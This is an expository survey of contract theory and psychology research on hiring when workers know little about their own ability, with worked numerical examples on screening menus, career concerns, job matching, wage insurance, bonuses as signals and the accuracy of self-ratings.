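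The working version, Courty and Li (1998), gives an airline example. Half the potential buyers are leisure travellers who value a ticket at $600 for certain. The other half are business travellers who are equally likely to value it at $1,000 or at nothing. If the airline waits until everyone knows their plans, it earns the most by charging $600. For every 100 potential buyers, it sells 75 tickets and takes in $45,000. If it instead offers two tickets in advance, one at $600 with no refund and one at $1,000 with a full refund, leisure travellers buy the first, business travellers buy the second, and the airline takes in $55,000 after refunds. Courty and Li put the gain at a third, which is correct if business travellers make up half of those who actually fly, rather than half of the potential buyers.

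A similar pair of contracts could work in hiring. Suppose a job is worth 110 to the employer, and half the workers know it will cost them 50. It will cost each of the others either 20 or 140, with equal probability, but they don't yet know which. If the employer waits until everyone knows their cost, the best wage it can offer is 50, and its profit averages 45 per worker. Before then, it can offer a binding contract that pays 50 and another that pays 20 but lets workers leave freely once they learn their cost. The unsure workers would lose 30 on average under the binding contract, so they choose the lower pay with the right to leave. The employer's average profit rises to 52.5. An unsure worker who finds the job easy will wish they had taken the binding contract, just as a business traveller who ends up flying wishes they had bought the cheap ticket.

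The sorting depends on the first contract being binding. If everyone could leave without loss, the unsure workers would also choose the contract paying 50, and the employer would be back to 45. Courty and Li likewise point out that a seller cannot use refund terms to tell customers apart when no ticket costs more than its refund. A trial period that anyone can leave without loss lets recruits learn whether the job suits them, but it doesn't induce them to reveal their hunches beforehand. Low pay during the trial could do so, because a worker who leaves has already given something up, as with the mild fine that Stiglitz describes.

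The comparison with airline tickets is imperfect because an airline learns about a passenger's plans only from what the passenger does, whereas an employer watches recruits at work and can dismiss them. Courty and Li also assume that the seller keeps to its announced terms, though they note that it would be tempted to change them both before and after customers learn their valuations.

Their most useful result for hiring concerns the value of early knowledge. In one version of the model, a customer's valuation is θt + (1 − θ)ε, where t is what they know when they sign, ε is a later surprise with the same odds for everyone, and θ is the weight on early knowledge. Under a standard condition on how t varies among customers, the best contract for type t delivers the product only if the final valuation exceeds its production cost by θ(1 − F(t))/f(t). Here f(t) is the density of customers at t,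 and 1 − F(t) is the share with higher types. When θ is zero, this gap disappears and the seller takes the whole gain from trade, but when θ is one, the seller can do no better than an ordinary monopolist. The formula does not include the spread of ε. By the same reasoning, an employer would owe no extra rent for a job whose difficulty was harder to predict, provided that every recruit faced the same odds.

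*Screening Frontiers* (2026) proves that a single nonrefundable price, rather than a menu, is best when the customers who expect to value the product more also tend to be less certain of its value in proportional terms. The airline example does not meet this condition, because the less certain group expects to value the ticket less, at $500 on average.

Crémer and Khalil's result can also fail when workers learn in stages. Terstiege's 2013 paper shows that if investigating the job before signing gives workers only a forecast of how hard it is, and the forecast costs little enough, the employer does better to encourage it. The employer benefits because workers have to choose between contracts while still partly uncertain, so they can't always end up with the terms that suit them best. This advantage disappears when investigating reveals everything, as Crémer and Khalil assume.

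### Workers too sure that the job will be easy

In all these models, workers know the true odds. The first chapter of Downs (2020), *Essays on Optimal Contracts with Overconfidence*, drops that assumption and also gives the employer a reason to want the worker to learn their own cost of doing the job. The job is worth doing only if that cost is low, which the worker can find out only after signing.

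In this version of the example, the job is worth 42, so it isn't worth doing when it costs the worker 60. After signing, the worker can spend 1 to learn their cost, but the employer cannot see whether they have done so. The true chance of a low cost is still one half, but the worker believes it is p. The employer and the worker know they disagree, and neither changes their mind.

The contract sets one payment for doing the job and another for reporting that it is too hard and dropping it. The second can be negative, in which case the worker pays the employer. Downs's formulas give these results:

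| Worker's belief p | Pay for doing the job | Worker owes if they drop it | Does the worker look? | Employer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 18 | Yes | 10 |
| 0.90 | 24 | 26 | Yes | 22 |
| 0.94 | 22.4 | 20.9 | Yes | 20.3 |
| 0.99 | 20.4 | Must do the job | No | 21.6 |

Overconfidence at first helps the employer. A worker who is 90% sure the job will be easy will sign for much lower pay, and will accept a large penalty for dropping the job because they think they are unlikely to have to pay it. Downs calls this the participation effect.

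The same confidence makes looking seem less worthwhile. A worker who is 90% sure the job will be easy expects looking to change their decision only one time in ten. If looking costs 1, dropping a hard job must therefore leave them 10 better off than continuing. At 94% confidence, the difference must be about 17. The employer knows that the job will be hard half the time, so this concession is far more expensive than the worker thinks. As the worker's confidence rises, the cost of the concession eventually grows faster than the savings on pay. Downs calls this the incentive effect.

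Above a belief of about 0.944, the employer stops trying to get the worker to check how hard the job is, and pays them to do it however hard it turns out to be. Profit then rises again, because the worker signs for less pay as the belief rises. Above about 0.974, no contract could get the worker to check, because the reward for reporting a hard job would have to be so large that they would report one without checking. Profit dips in the middle only if checking costs little. If it costs too much, the employer abandons it before profit begins to fall.

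Underconfidence, by contrast, only hurts the employer. A worker who puts their chance of a low cost at 0.25 thinks the job is probably too hard and is tempted to say so without checking, and the employer's profit falls from 10 to 9.

Downs contrasts this with earlier models in which overconfident agents gather more information. Agents in those models overestimate how much they will learn, while agents in Downs's model overestimate how good the news will be. In the third chapter, Downs applies several definitions of overconfidence to a general version of the model and finds that the effects of overconfidence on signing, information gathering and profit all depend on the definition.

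### Losses and the right to quit

The employer gains from workers' ignorance only if some workers take a loss. At a price of 40, a worker whose cost turns out to be 60 loses 20. If limited savings or a legal cap means workers can lose at most 5, the price cannot fall below 55, even if no worker can learn their cost before signing. Terstiege's 2013 paper cites a result by Krähmer and Strausz that contracts with several stages offer no advantage over simpler ones when agents' losses are limited in this way. Workers who dislike risk would also want more than 40, for the same reason that Stiglitz's workers refused a free test.

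The worker must also be willing to stay after learning that the job is hard. If quitting costs a worker k, high-cost workers will stay only at a price of at least 60 − k, so a price of 40 requires an exit penalty of at least 20. If workers can leave freely, an employer who pays 40 keeps only the low-cost half and earns 35 on average. The employer does best to pay 60, which gives low-cost workers their full rent of 40 even though they knew nothing about their cost when they signed.

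## Careers in which the worker knows no more than the employer

If neither the recruit nor the employer knows the recruit's ability at the start, and both learn about it from the same results on the job, the recruit never has private knowledge of it to reveal. The employer therefore needs no self-selection constraint on ability and pays no information rent for it.

### Working hard while ability is unknown

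Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which appeared in 1982 and again in 1999, explains why people may work hard without a bonus. Their results today affect what employers think of them, and therefore what they earn later. Economists call this motive career concerns.

In the model, a worker's output in period t is

y_t = η + a_t + ε_t

where η is ability, a_t is effort and ε_t is luck. Employers see output but none of its three parts. The worker chooses the effort but doesn't know η either, and both sides begin with the same normally distributed belief about it. Luck also follows a normal distribution, with an average of zero. Pay cannot depend on current output, and employers compete, so the wage equals expected ability plus expected effort:

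w_t = m_t + a_t*

Here m_t is the current estimate of ability and a_t* is the effort employers expect. After each period, they subtract the expected effort from output and average the remainder with their earlier estimate:

m_(t+1) = [h_t m_t + h_ε (y_t − a_t*)] / (h_t + h_ε)

The weights are precisions, meaning one divided by the variance. The precision of the estimate, h_t, grows by h_ε each period, so each new result moves the estimate less than the one before.

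Suppose a career lasts two periods, average ability is 100, and ability varies as much as luck does. The employer then gives the first result a weight of one half when estimating ability. Effort a costs the worker a²/20, so one more unit costs a/10. The worker makes no effort in the second period because there is no later wage to influence. In the first period, an extra unit of effort raises output by 1 and the next wage by 0.5, so the worker chooses an effort of 5. The efficient level is 10, where one more unit costs as much as it produces.

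Employers expect an effort of 5 and pay 105. If output is 125, they subtract 5, average the remaining 120 with 100, and pay 110 in the second period. If output is 95, the same calculation gives second-period pay of 95. Employers already expect the effort, so it does not mislead them about the worker's ability, but a worker who slacked would save 1.25 in effort and lose 2.5 in later pay. The effort constraint therefore holds without a bonus.

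Workers who misjudge their own ability still choose the same effort. An extra unit of effort adds 0.5 to the next wage whatever the worker's ability, so someone who wrongly puts their ability at 130 still chooses an effort of 5, but expects a larger raise than they are likely to get. This result depends on ability and effort adding to output separately. If effort produces more when the worker is more able, then workers' confidence in their ability affects how much effort they choose.

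The incentive fades as ability becomes known. A worker who can influence only one later wage exerts effort of 5 with no track record, but only 0.9 after nine earlier results, because employers give the tenth result a weight of one eleventh. In a ten-period career without discounting, each result affects every later wage, so effort starts at about 19, nearly twice the efficient level. It falls to 6.5 in the fifth period and 1 in the ninth. Holmström shows that the incentive can last if ability keeps changing, since employers then always have something to learn. Heinsalu (2018) corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and clarified its assumptions, but the results remained qualitatively the same.

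Explicit incentives still matter alongside career concerns. Camargo, Lange and Pastorino (2022) note in *On the Role of Learning, Human Capital, and Performance Incentives for Wages* that performance pay is generally only a small fraction of total pay. In their model, where employers also learn about workers' ability, performance pay nevertheless shapes wages over a career, partly by encouraging workers to acquire skills.

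### Discovering whether the job fits

A worker may do badly in one job and well in another. In *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover* (1979), Jovanovic assumes that neither the worker nor the employer knows beforehand how productive the worker will be in a particular job. Both find out as the worker does the job, and poor matches end.

Mukoyama (2005), in *Models of Wage Dynamics*, gives a version with two kinds of match and two levels of output. Suppose a worker fits half of all jobs and produces 100 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. The probability of a good year is 0.8 in a job that fits and 0.4 in one that doesn't. Employers compete and pay expected output, so a new recruit earns 60.

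After a good year, the chance that the job fits rises to two thirds, and the wage to about 67. After a bad year, the chance falls to one quarter, and the worker would earn only 50 by staying. They leave and start a new job at 60, because the bad year is evidence only about fit with the old one. Average pay in the second year is 64. Nobody has become more skilled, so the extra 4 comes entirely from being able to leave a job that probably doesn't fit.

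Adding a third year to the model also explains why workers who have been in a job longer are less likely to leave. Forty percent of recruits leave after their first year. Those who stay have had a good year, so the job probably fits them, and only a third of them leave after the second. The ones who leave then have had a bad second year, which lowers their chance of fitting the job to 40% and their expected output to 56, less than a newcomer's.

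A firm that has to cut staff may prefer to dismiss a long-serving worker whose record has shown them to be mediocre instead of a new one, as Taber points out in the lecture slides *Matching*. The newcomer might still turn out to be very good, and the firm can let them go later if they don't.

A worker with full self-knowledge would recognise a poor match before accepting the job. If the worker and employer instead learn about the match together during the job, this can explain why people quit jobs they chose freely, without assuming that their circumstances changed or that they made a mistake.

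### Insurance against bad news

If ability is equally useful to every employer, a worker cannot escape a bad result by changing jobs. In Harris and Holmström (1982), *A Theory of Wage Dynamics*, firms insure workers against this risk. The workers dislike risk, while the firms are indifferent to it. Workers don't know their own ability, and firms learn about it at the same time as they do.

If the same numbers instead describe a difference in general ability, a worker paid their expected output each year would earn 60 at first, then 67 after a good year or 50 after a bad one. The firm can instead offer about 57 in the first year and promise never to cut the wage. Each worker gives up 2.9 in the first year. In return, the 40% who have a bad year earn 7.1 more than their expected output, so the firm breaks even.

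The firm cannot go further and pay everyone 60 in both years, because workers who had a good year would leave for 67. In general, wages never fall, and they rise only when the worker's market value exceeds the current wage. This result relies on firms keeping their promises, workers being free to leave, and, as Mukoyama notes, workers being unable to borrow.

This explains why a worker's pay may stay the same after the employer's opinion of the worker has fallen. It also provides some of the insurance against a bad result that Stiglitz's workers lacked.

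Workers' private knowledge of their own ability would undermine the arrangement. A worker who knew they were able would lose 1.4 on average over the two years by accepting the insurance, while one who knew they were less able would gain 1.4. If able workers declined it, this adverse selection would force the firm to lower the starting wage. Overconfidence has a similar effect, because a less able worker who is certain of being able would also decline the insurance, even though it would pay them more on average.

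Pay behaves differently when outside offers are rare and firms cannot commit to wages. *Motivation Under Monopsony* (2026) combines career concerns with a market in which wages change only when one side can credibly threaten to end the relationship. In its model, workers get small raises after doing unexpectedly well and large cuts after doing unexpectedly badly. How pay responds to news therefore depends on who can leave and whose promises are binding, as well as on shared learning.

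### Evidence from wages and turnover

Moscarini (2003), in *Job Matching and the Wage Distribution*, lists several regularities that fit job matching. Pay rises with time in a job, and workers who have been in a job longer are less inclined to look for another. The chance that a job ends rises briefly at first and then falls. The brief rise fits learning especially well, because it takes some time to discover that a match is poor, and workers who knew at the outset would have refused the job.

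Mincer and Jovanovic tested a rival explanation, the "mover-stayer" model, in which some people are more inclined to change jobs than others. In that model, workers who have been in a job longer are less likely to leave only because they are the kind of people who stay. Taking account of a worker's earlier moves weakened the link between time in the job and leaving but did not remove it, so they rejected the model. They also found that differences in mobility during the first decade of work did not predict long-run differences in earnings. This fits young people trying out jobs better than employers weeding out the less able.

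None of this settles whether workers started out knowing as little about their ability as their employers did. Weiss and Wang's sorting model produces much the same pattern, although its workers know their productivity from the start. Mukoyama describes Edward Lazear's explanation, in which pay rises over time even without uncertainty about ability. Firms underpay workers early and overpay them later, so that a worker caught cheating has a lot to lose.

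Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret found in 2001 that, as young Americans gained experience, their wages became more closely tied to their scores on an ability test that employers generally had not seen. This is good evidence that employers learn. But wages would follow the same pattern if the workers had known their ability all along and could not prove it.

Moscarini is equally cautious about job matching, and writes that its empirically supported predictions would also follow from models in which matches improve or deteriorate without anyone learning. Even the long upper tail of the wage distribution can come either from shared learning or from workers who know beforehand what they are good at. Moscarini proposes a sharper test. If luck affects output more, learning slows, fewer workers identify a good match, and wages at the top become less unequal. In standard models where everyone can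 observe productivity, more variable productivity increases inequality instead. This test would show whether learning occurs, but not whether the employer and the worker knew the same amount at the start.

### When a bonus is bad news

Sometimes the employer knows more than the worker. A manager who has watched many people attempt a task may know better than a new recruit how hard it is, or how well someone with the recruit's record will do. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, study what workers infer from the rewards such an employer offers. The self-selection constraint then applies to the employer, who must prefer to make each type of worker the offer meant for that type.

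Suppose a task costs a worker 20 in effort. Success is worth 30 to the worker, in satisfaction or experience, and 60 to the employer. Able workers succeed with probability 0.8 and less able ones with probability 0.4, and half the workers are able. The employer knows each worker's ability. Each worker has only a hint of their own ability, and the hint is right 80% of the time.

If workers knew their own ability, able workers would value the attempt at 0.8 × 30 = 24 and make it without a bonus. Less able workers would value it at 12 and would need a bonus of 20, paid on success, to make it.

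If workers don't know their type and the employer offers the same terms, those who get no bonus offer conclude that they are able, and all of them work. The employer would then gain by withholding the bonus from less able workers too, earning 0.4 × 60 = 24 from each instead of 16. But if it always did so, workers could infer nothing about their ability from not being offered a bonus. Those with an unfavourable hint would value the attempt at only 14.4 and refuse. Since four in five less able workers have such a hint, the employer would earn an average of only 4.8 from each less able worker.

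In equilibrium, the employer withholds the bonus from one in eight less able workers. A worker with an unfavourable hint and no bonus then has a two-thirds chance of being able, which makes the attempt worth exactly 20. If such workers make the attempt with probability 7/12, the employer earns 16 from a less able worker with or without the bonus, so it has no reason to change its policy.

Only less able workers receive a bonus in this equilibrium, so they learn from the offer what the employer thinks. The bonus still works in the short run, because they all make the attempt. If the employer later withdraws it, they all stop, including the one in five who, before the offer, had a favourable hint, valued the attempt at 21.6, and would have worked for nothing.

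The employer gives bonuses to workers who would otherwise be unlikely to try. These workers succeed 40% of the time, against about 68% for those without a bonus, so an outsider comparing the two rates could easily conclude, wrongly, that the bonus harms performance even in the short run.

The more confident workers are in their ability beforehand, the less the employer uses bonuses. If 80% of workers were able, and everyone knew this share, the employer would withhold the bonus from half of the less able workers instead of one in eight.

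A worker can also take a fixed payment as good news about their ability. In one equilibrium, the employer gives able workers 8 in advance and no bonus, and gives less able workers only the bonus of 20. An employer with a less able worker gains nothing by offering the advance payment instead, because it would earn 24 − 8 = 16, the same as with the bonus. An employer with an able worker earns 40 with the advance payment and would earn 32 with the bonus. Bénabou and Tirole establish this equilibrium for hints that are not too informative, which in this example means right less than two thirds of the time.

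A bonus is bad news only if the employer knows something about the worker or the task that the worker doesn't, and is more inclined to offer the bonus when the worker is less able or the task less attractive. Without fixed payments, the employer must also be unsure what the worker has heard from other sources. Otherwise it could predict the worker's response to every offer and would have no reason to treat the two types differently.

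An employee can reasonably draw the opposite inference when able workers are the ones worth encouraging. A manager on a fixed salary who is promoted to lead a new division, with pay tied to its results, can take the new terms as a sign of trust. An unexpected reward after the work is done can also be good news, because it shows that the employer thought well of the result.

Much of the evidence that Bénabou and Tirole cite comes from outside employment. Edward Deci found that students paid to work on an interesting puzzle later spent less of their free time on it than unpaid students did. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that paying people for answers to IQ-test questions lowered their performance unless the payment was large enough. These results fit the model, but they don't show that the participants drew conclusions about their own ability. Bénabou and Tirole expect the effect to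 be weaker in many workplaces, where everyone with the same job description gets the same terms, so workers learn little about themselves from an offer.

### Paying everyone alike

Employers may offer uniform terms to avoid revealing their evaluations of workers. Fang and Moscarini (2002) consider a firm whose many workers can see one another's contracts in *Overconfidence, Morale and Wage-Setting Policies*. The firm has privately evaluated each worker, and each evaluation is right with probability α. It can base pay on the evaluations, which reveals them, or offer everyone the same contract.

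Workers start out believing that they are able with probability p, while the firm puts it at q. Each side knows the other's belief and thinks it wrong. Workers nevertheless respond rationally to an evaluation. A good one raises their belief to

pα / [pα + (1 − p)(1 − α)]

and a bad one lowers it to

p(1 − α) / [p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α].

Suppose α is 0.9 and the firm correctly believes that half the workers are able. If workers also put their own chance of being able at 0.5, a good evaluation raises it to 0.9 and a bad one lowers it to 0.1. If they start at 0.8, a good evaluation raises it only to 0.97, but a bad one lowers it to 0.31. Confident workers therefore stand to lose much more from a bad evaluation than they gain from a good one.

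A simplified version shows how this affects the wage bill. Suppose working hard costs a worker 12 and gives able workers a 0.8 chance of success and less able ones 0.4, while workers who don't work hard always fail. The firm pays only a bonus for success, and a worker who feels less able needs a larger one. If workers start with the right belief about their ability, the firm spends an average of 12 per worker whether it shares its evaluations or keeps them secret. If they start out believing they have a 0.8 chance of being able, the firm can keep its evaluations secret and pay a uniform bonus of 16.7, which costs an average of 10 per worker. If it shares them, it must pay a bonus of 15.2 after a good evaluation and 22.9 after a bad one, which costs an average of 10.8, so secrecy saves 0.8 per worker.

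Fang and Moscarini let workers vary how hard they work. Separate contracts then have an advantage that this version leaves out, because the firm can fit each bonus to the worker's likely ability. They call this the sorting effect. A net loss of effort works against it when bad news discourages some workers more than good news encourages others.

In Fang and Moscarini's numerical examples, uniform pay is better for the firm only if workers are clearly more confident than the firm is in their ability. It is worse again when workers are almost certain of being able, because a bad evaluation then barely changes their belief. The required overconfidence grows as evaluations become more accurate or workers differ more in ability, since both make sorting more valuable. Fang and Moscarini conjecture, but do not prove in general, that uniform pay is worse when the two sides start with the same belief.

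Uniform pay also depends on several other conditions. Effort must be more productive for abler workers, so that confidence encourages it. Workers must also accept evaluations as evidence of their own ability. If they dismissed bad news as bad luck and took credit for good news, the firm would do better to offer different workers different terms. Finally, workers must be able to see their colleagues' offers. A firm that offers one worker better terms then also changes what the others believe about themselves, which makes uniform pay easier to sustain than in a relationship with a single worker.

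Uniform pay also preserves the overconfidence that makes it profitable. Workers with poor evaluations never hear about them, and a less able workforce has more such workers. In *Morale Hazard*, the later version of the paper, Fang and Moscarini report that firms are more likely to compress wages when productivity is low. In the 2002 examples, however, the overconfidence needed for uniform pay first falls and then rises with productivity, so the claim holds over only part of the range.

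Truman Bewley's interviews with more than three hundred executives and personnel managers, published in 1999, provide some support. An overwhelming number of the firms believed that cutting selected workers' pay would damage morale, and they preferred layoffs. Harris and Holmström's insurance could also explain a reluctance to cut pay. But Bewley also found that cuts for everybody, starting with management, would not harm morale, because they would credibly show that the company was in trouble. That fits Fang and Moscarini's account better than insurance, since a cut for everybody reveals nothing about any one worker's ability, but a simple dislike of unfair treatment would explain it just as well.

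## How closely self-ratings track measured ability

Psychologists measure how well people know their own ability by asking them to rate themselves, measuring their performance with a test or a supervisor's judgement, and calculating the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that self-ratings rise exactly in line with performance, and 0 means that they don't help predict who performs better.

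Errors that everybody shares don't affect the correlation. If every applicant overestimated their test score by exactly ten points, the correlation between estimated and actual scores would still be 1. An employer who knew about such an error could allow for it by moving the cutoff between two contracts. Errors that vary between workers are a bigger problem because they put workers in the wrong order.

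### Estimates since 1982

In 1982, Paul Mabe and Stephen West published an early meta-analysis, which pooled studies of 12 kinds of ability, including athletic, clerical, interpersonal and managerial skills. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, report that its 267 correlations between self-rated and measured ability, from 55 studies, averaged 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the correlations were normally distributed, about a third would lie below 0.04 or above 0.54.

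Only 12 of those correlations concerned intelligence. Freund and Kasten (2011), in *How Smart Do You Think You Are?*, found 154 correlations in 41 studies that compared people's estimates of their cognitive ability with their scores on standardized tests. The correlations averaged 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.19. They ranged from −0.25 to 0.85, but the most extreme ones came from samples of 42 people or fewer.

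Zell and Krizan then combined 22 meta-analyses, including these two, and again found an average of 0.29. The 22 figures ranged from 0.09, for nonverbal skills such as telling from someone's manner whether they are lying, to 0.63, for competence in a language. Their standard deviation was only 0.11, but each figure is itself an average, so results vary much more between individual studies. Many of the meta-analyses also share data, so the second average of 0.29 is not independent confirmation of the first.

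The estimate for intelligence has barely changed with newer data. Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, added studies from 2011 onwards to Freund and Kasten's and found an average correlation of 0.30 across 115 samples and 36,833 people. They also recalculated the average in almost 5,000 ways, for instance by including only some kinds of study, and it was positive and statistically significant in 96% of them. Freund and Kasten had expected accuracy to improve as people gained access to free intelligence tests online, but neither they nor Patzl and colleagues found convincing evidence of a change over time.

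Self-ratings of job performance agree less closely with outside measures. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) reports an average correlation of 0.22 between workers' self-ratings and their supervisors' ratings of them, across 115 samples and 37,752 workers. The correlations in the six meta-analyses of vocational skills in Zell and Krizan's synthesis average 0.26 and range from 0.19 to 0.36. At least one of the six measured how satisfied workers were with themselves, which is a looser measure of what they believed about their ability.

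### What an employer learns from a self-rating

Suppose that self-ratings and ability both follow a normal distribution, with correlation r. Among people who rate themselves above the median, the share who really are above it is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the angle in radians. When r is 0.29, the share is 59%, compared with 50% for people chosen at random. An employer who hired 100 people because they placed themselves in the top half would get about 59 who belonged there and 41 who did not.

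| What people rated | Average correlation | Share of the self-rated top half who belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal skills | 0.09 | 53% |
| Job performance, compared with supervisors' ratings | 0.22 | 57% |
| All abilities in Zell and Krizan's synthesis | 0.29 | 59% |
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 60% |
| Language competence | 0.63 | 72% |

Self-ratings are somewhat more useful to an employer looking for outstanding people. With a correlation of 0.29, about a third of those who rate themselves in the top fifth are really in it, compared with a fifth of people chosen at random.

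Self-ratings only slightly improve an estimate of one person's score. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, an employer who guessed that everybody was average would typically be wrong by 15 points. Freund and Kasten calculate that using self-estimates that correlate at 0.33 with measured intelligence reduces the typical error only to 14.2 points. A good intelligence test has a typical error of about 4.7 points.

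The earlier hiring examples therefore made generous assumptions about how accurate workers' hints are. A hint that is right 70% of the time corresponds to a correlation of 0.59, and one that is right 80% of the time to 0.81. In Stiglitz's example, workers kept paying for the test only if their hints were right at least 85% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.89.

In the earlier sales job example, applicants choose between a fixed wage of 50 and a base of 20 plus a bonus of 60. If their hints are right 59% of the time, those with a good hint put their chance of success at about 0.64 and those with a bad one at about 0.56, so everyone takes the bonus contract. The employer can separate the two groups only with a fixed wage between about 54 and 58. When hints were right 80% of the time, any wage between 49 and 63 would work. Even with the right wage, 41 of every 100 workers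 on the bonus contract would be less able.

### Compared with interviews and ability tests

Employers can also judge applicants by tests and interviews. Freund and Kasten cite a 1998 estimate by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter that scores on cognitive ability tests correlate 0.51 with job performance, after corrections for measurement error and for the narrow range of ability among people who get hired. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that such corrections had often been too large. They estimated the correlation at 0.31 for cognitive ability tests, 0.42 for structured interviews (in which every applicant answers the same questions), and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

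By the same formula, 64% of applicants in the top half on a structured interview would be in the top half of performers, compared with 60% for an ability test and 56% for an unstructured interview. Heidemeier and Moser's correlation for self-rated job performance rises to 0.34 after correction, which gives 61%. Workers' self-ratings thus appear to be about as informative as an ability test.

That comparison makes self-ratings look more accurate than they would be in hiring, because those workers were rating their performance in a job they already did. An applicant has to predict performance in a job they may never have tried, and has a reason to exaggerate. Self-rated intelligence would help an employer even less. If it predicted job performance only through its link with tested intelligence, its correlation with performance would be about 0.30 × 0.31, or 0.09.

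Workers' choices can be useful even when the employer is the better judge of ability, as long as workers know something the employer doesn't. Suppose a structured interview correlates 0.42 with performance, workers' beliefs correlate 0.34 with it, and the two correlate 0.3 with each other. The best combination of both correlates 0.48 with performance, and the share of workers picked for the top half who belong there rises from 64% to 66%. An employer who already interviews well therefore gains little from a menu of contracts, and must weigh that gain against any information rent the menu creates.

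### When people judge themselves more accurately

People judge specific skills better than broad ones. In seven meta-analyses that allowed the comparison, Zell and Krizan found an average correlation with measured ability of 0.28 for specific self-ratings and 0.18 for general ones. People can define a broad ability in a way that flatters them. Someone who plays tennis well and swims badly can judge their athletic ability by their tennis. *Self-perceptions of creativity do not always reflect actual creative performance* (2014) reports that people's ratings of their creativity on particular tasks tracked their performance on those tasks, but their general confidence in their creativity did not.

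This favours contracts over interviews, because a worker offered a bonus for selling 40 policies in a quarter has to judge whether they can sell that many, which is a narrower question than whether they are a good salesperson.

Self-ratings also seem to track measured ability slightly more closely on familiar tasks, though this evidence comes from only two meta-analyses, on memory and sport. The correlation averaged 0.32 for familiar tasks and 0.26 for unfamiliar ones. It averaged 0.32 for simple tasks and 0.20 for highly complex ones.

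Feedback may explain much of why self-ratings are more accurate for some abilities than others. Language learners constantly find out whether they have understood and been understood, whereas people rarely learn whether someone they suspected of lying was. But the figure of 0.63 for language may be too high. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* pooled 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and found a correlation of 0.47. Accuracy in those studies depended partly on whether learners had criteria for judging themselves and had been trained to do so.

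Freund and Kasten estimate that the correlation between self-rated and measured ability is 0.16 higher for numerical ability than for general cognitive ability. They suggest that this is because pupils doing arithmetic at school see at once whether an answer is right. Patzl and colleagues also found that self-ratings were most accurate for numerical ability.

*Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa, 2020) describes a study in which Young Joon Park and Santos-Pinto paid poker and chess players for accurate forecasts of how they would place in tournaments. The chess players' forecasts were informative, but the poker players' were no better than random guesses. Chess players have ratings that record their past results, while luck makes a poker player's results harder to learn from. Results are also hard to learn from in many jobs. For example, a salesperson's good month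 may be due as much to the territory or the season as to skill.

People learn little about their ability from doing a task. Across four meta-analyses, self-ratings had a correlation of 0.27 with test scores when people rated themselves before the test and 0.29 when they rated themselves afterwards. Freund and Kasten point out that most people who had just taken an intelligence test had not yet seen their score. Zell and Krizan add that people who think highly of themselves find a task easier than others who perform equally well, so the experience can reinforce a mistaken belief.

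Several of these conditions can occur together. Freund and Kasten's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.56 when people rate their numerical ability against a named group, such as their classmates, and about 0.16 when they rate a less familiar ability, such as memory or mental speed, simply from low to high. Of the half of people who rate themselves highest, 69% would be in the top half of measured ability at the first correlation and 55% at the second. But the advantage of comparing oneself with others is uncertain, because it disappeared in Patzl and colleagues' larger set of studies after they controlled for the ability rated and the type of participant.

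Mabe and West also found that people rate themselves more accurately when they expect someone to check their ratings against an objective measure. Freund and Kasten could not retest this because too few later studies reported what participants expected. The finding matters for hiring because paying for results is a way to check a worker's self-rating. Mabe and West found that self-ratings were also more accurate when people were explicitly promised anonymity, which an applicant cannot have.

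Zell and Krizan compared averages without testing whether the differences were statistically significant, so the smaller differences may mean little. Together, though, the findings suggest that self-knowledge varies a great deal between applicants, even for the same job. A school-leaver applying for a first management job has to judge their ability at a complex and unfamiliar task that a supervisor will assess by opinion. A salesperson moving to a similar firm after ten years on commission can learn about their ability from past pay slips.

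### Errors in the measure of ability

Part of the gap between self-ratings and measured performance comes from mistakes in measuring performance. A worker who knows their ability perfectly will still disagree with a supervisor who misjudges it.

Zell and Krizan found ten meta-analyses that reported results both with and without a correction for measurement error. The correction raised the average correlation between self-ratings and performance from 0.27 to 0.35. Among people whose self-ratings are in the top half, the share whose ability is also in the top half would then rise from 59% to 61%.

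For job performance, the size of the correction depends on how reliable supervisors' ratings are. Zhou, Sackett and colleagues (2024) found in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate 0.65 on average, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers. To correct for this error, one divides the observed correlation by the square root of the correlation between supervisors' ratings, which raises Heidemeier and Moser's 0.22 to 0.27. Their own corrected figure is 0.34, presumably because they allowed for more error in the supervisors' ratings, in the workers' own, or in both.

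Self-ratings contain measurement error too, but correcting for it is harder to justify here. In the master's thesis *You (don't) know best what you can do*, Patzl (2021) found that the average correlation between self-rated and measured intelligence rose from 0.31 to 0.39 after a correction for unreliable measures. If the intelligence tests had a reliability of 0.90, correcting for their errors alone would raise the correlation only to about 0.33, so most of the increase would come from correcting the self-ratings. In the 2024 paper that followed, Patzl and colleagues had to estimate the reliability of 178 of the 278 self-assessments because the original studies did not report it.

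Whether that part of the correction belongs in a hiring model depends on where the error arises. If a worker has a steady, accurate belief about their ability but ticks the wrong box or interprets "good" differently from other people, the correction is right, because the worker will choose a contract based on the belief rather than the rating. But if the belief itself changes with the worker's mood, the worker may sign the bonus contract on a confident day. The error then affects the choice of contract, so the model should not correct for it.

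Even the fully corrected 0.39 implies that only 63% of people who place themselves in the top half belong there.

### Applicants are not the people in the studies

Self-ratings also correlate less with measured ability when people's abilities vary less. Applicants for an actuarial job can tell more easily whether they are better at mathematics than the average adult than whether they are better than the average applicant. If the correlation is 0.29 in the general population and applicants' abilities vary only 70% as much, the correlation among applicants falls to about 0.21, and the share of top-half self-ratings that are correct falls to 57%.

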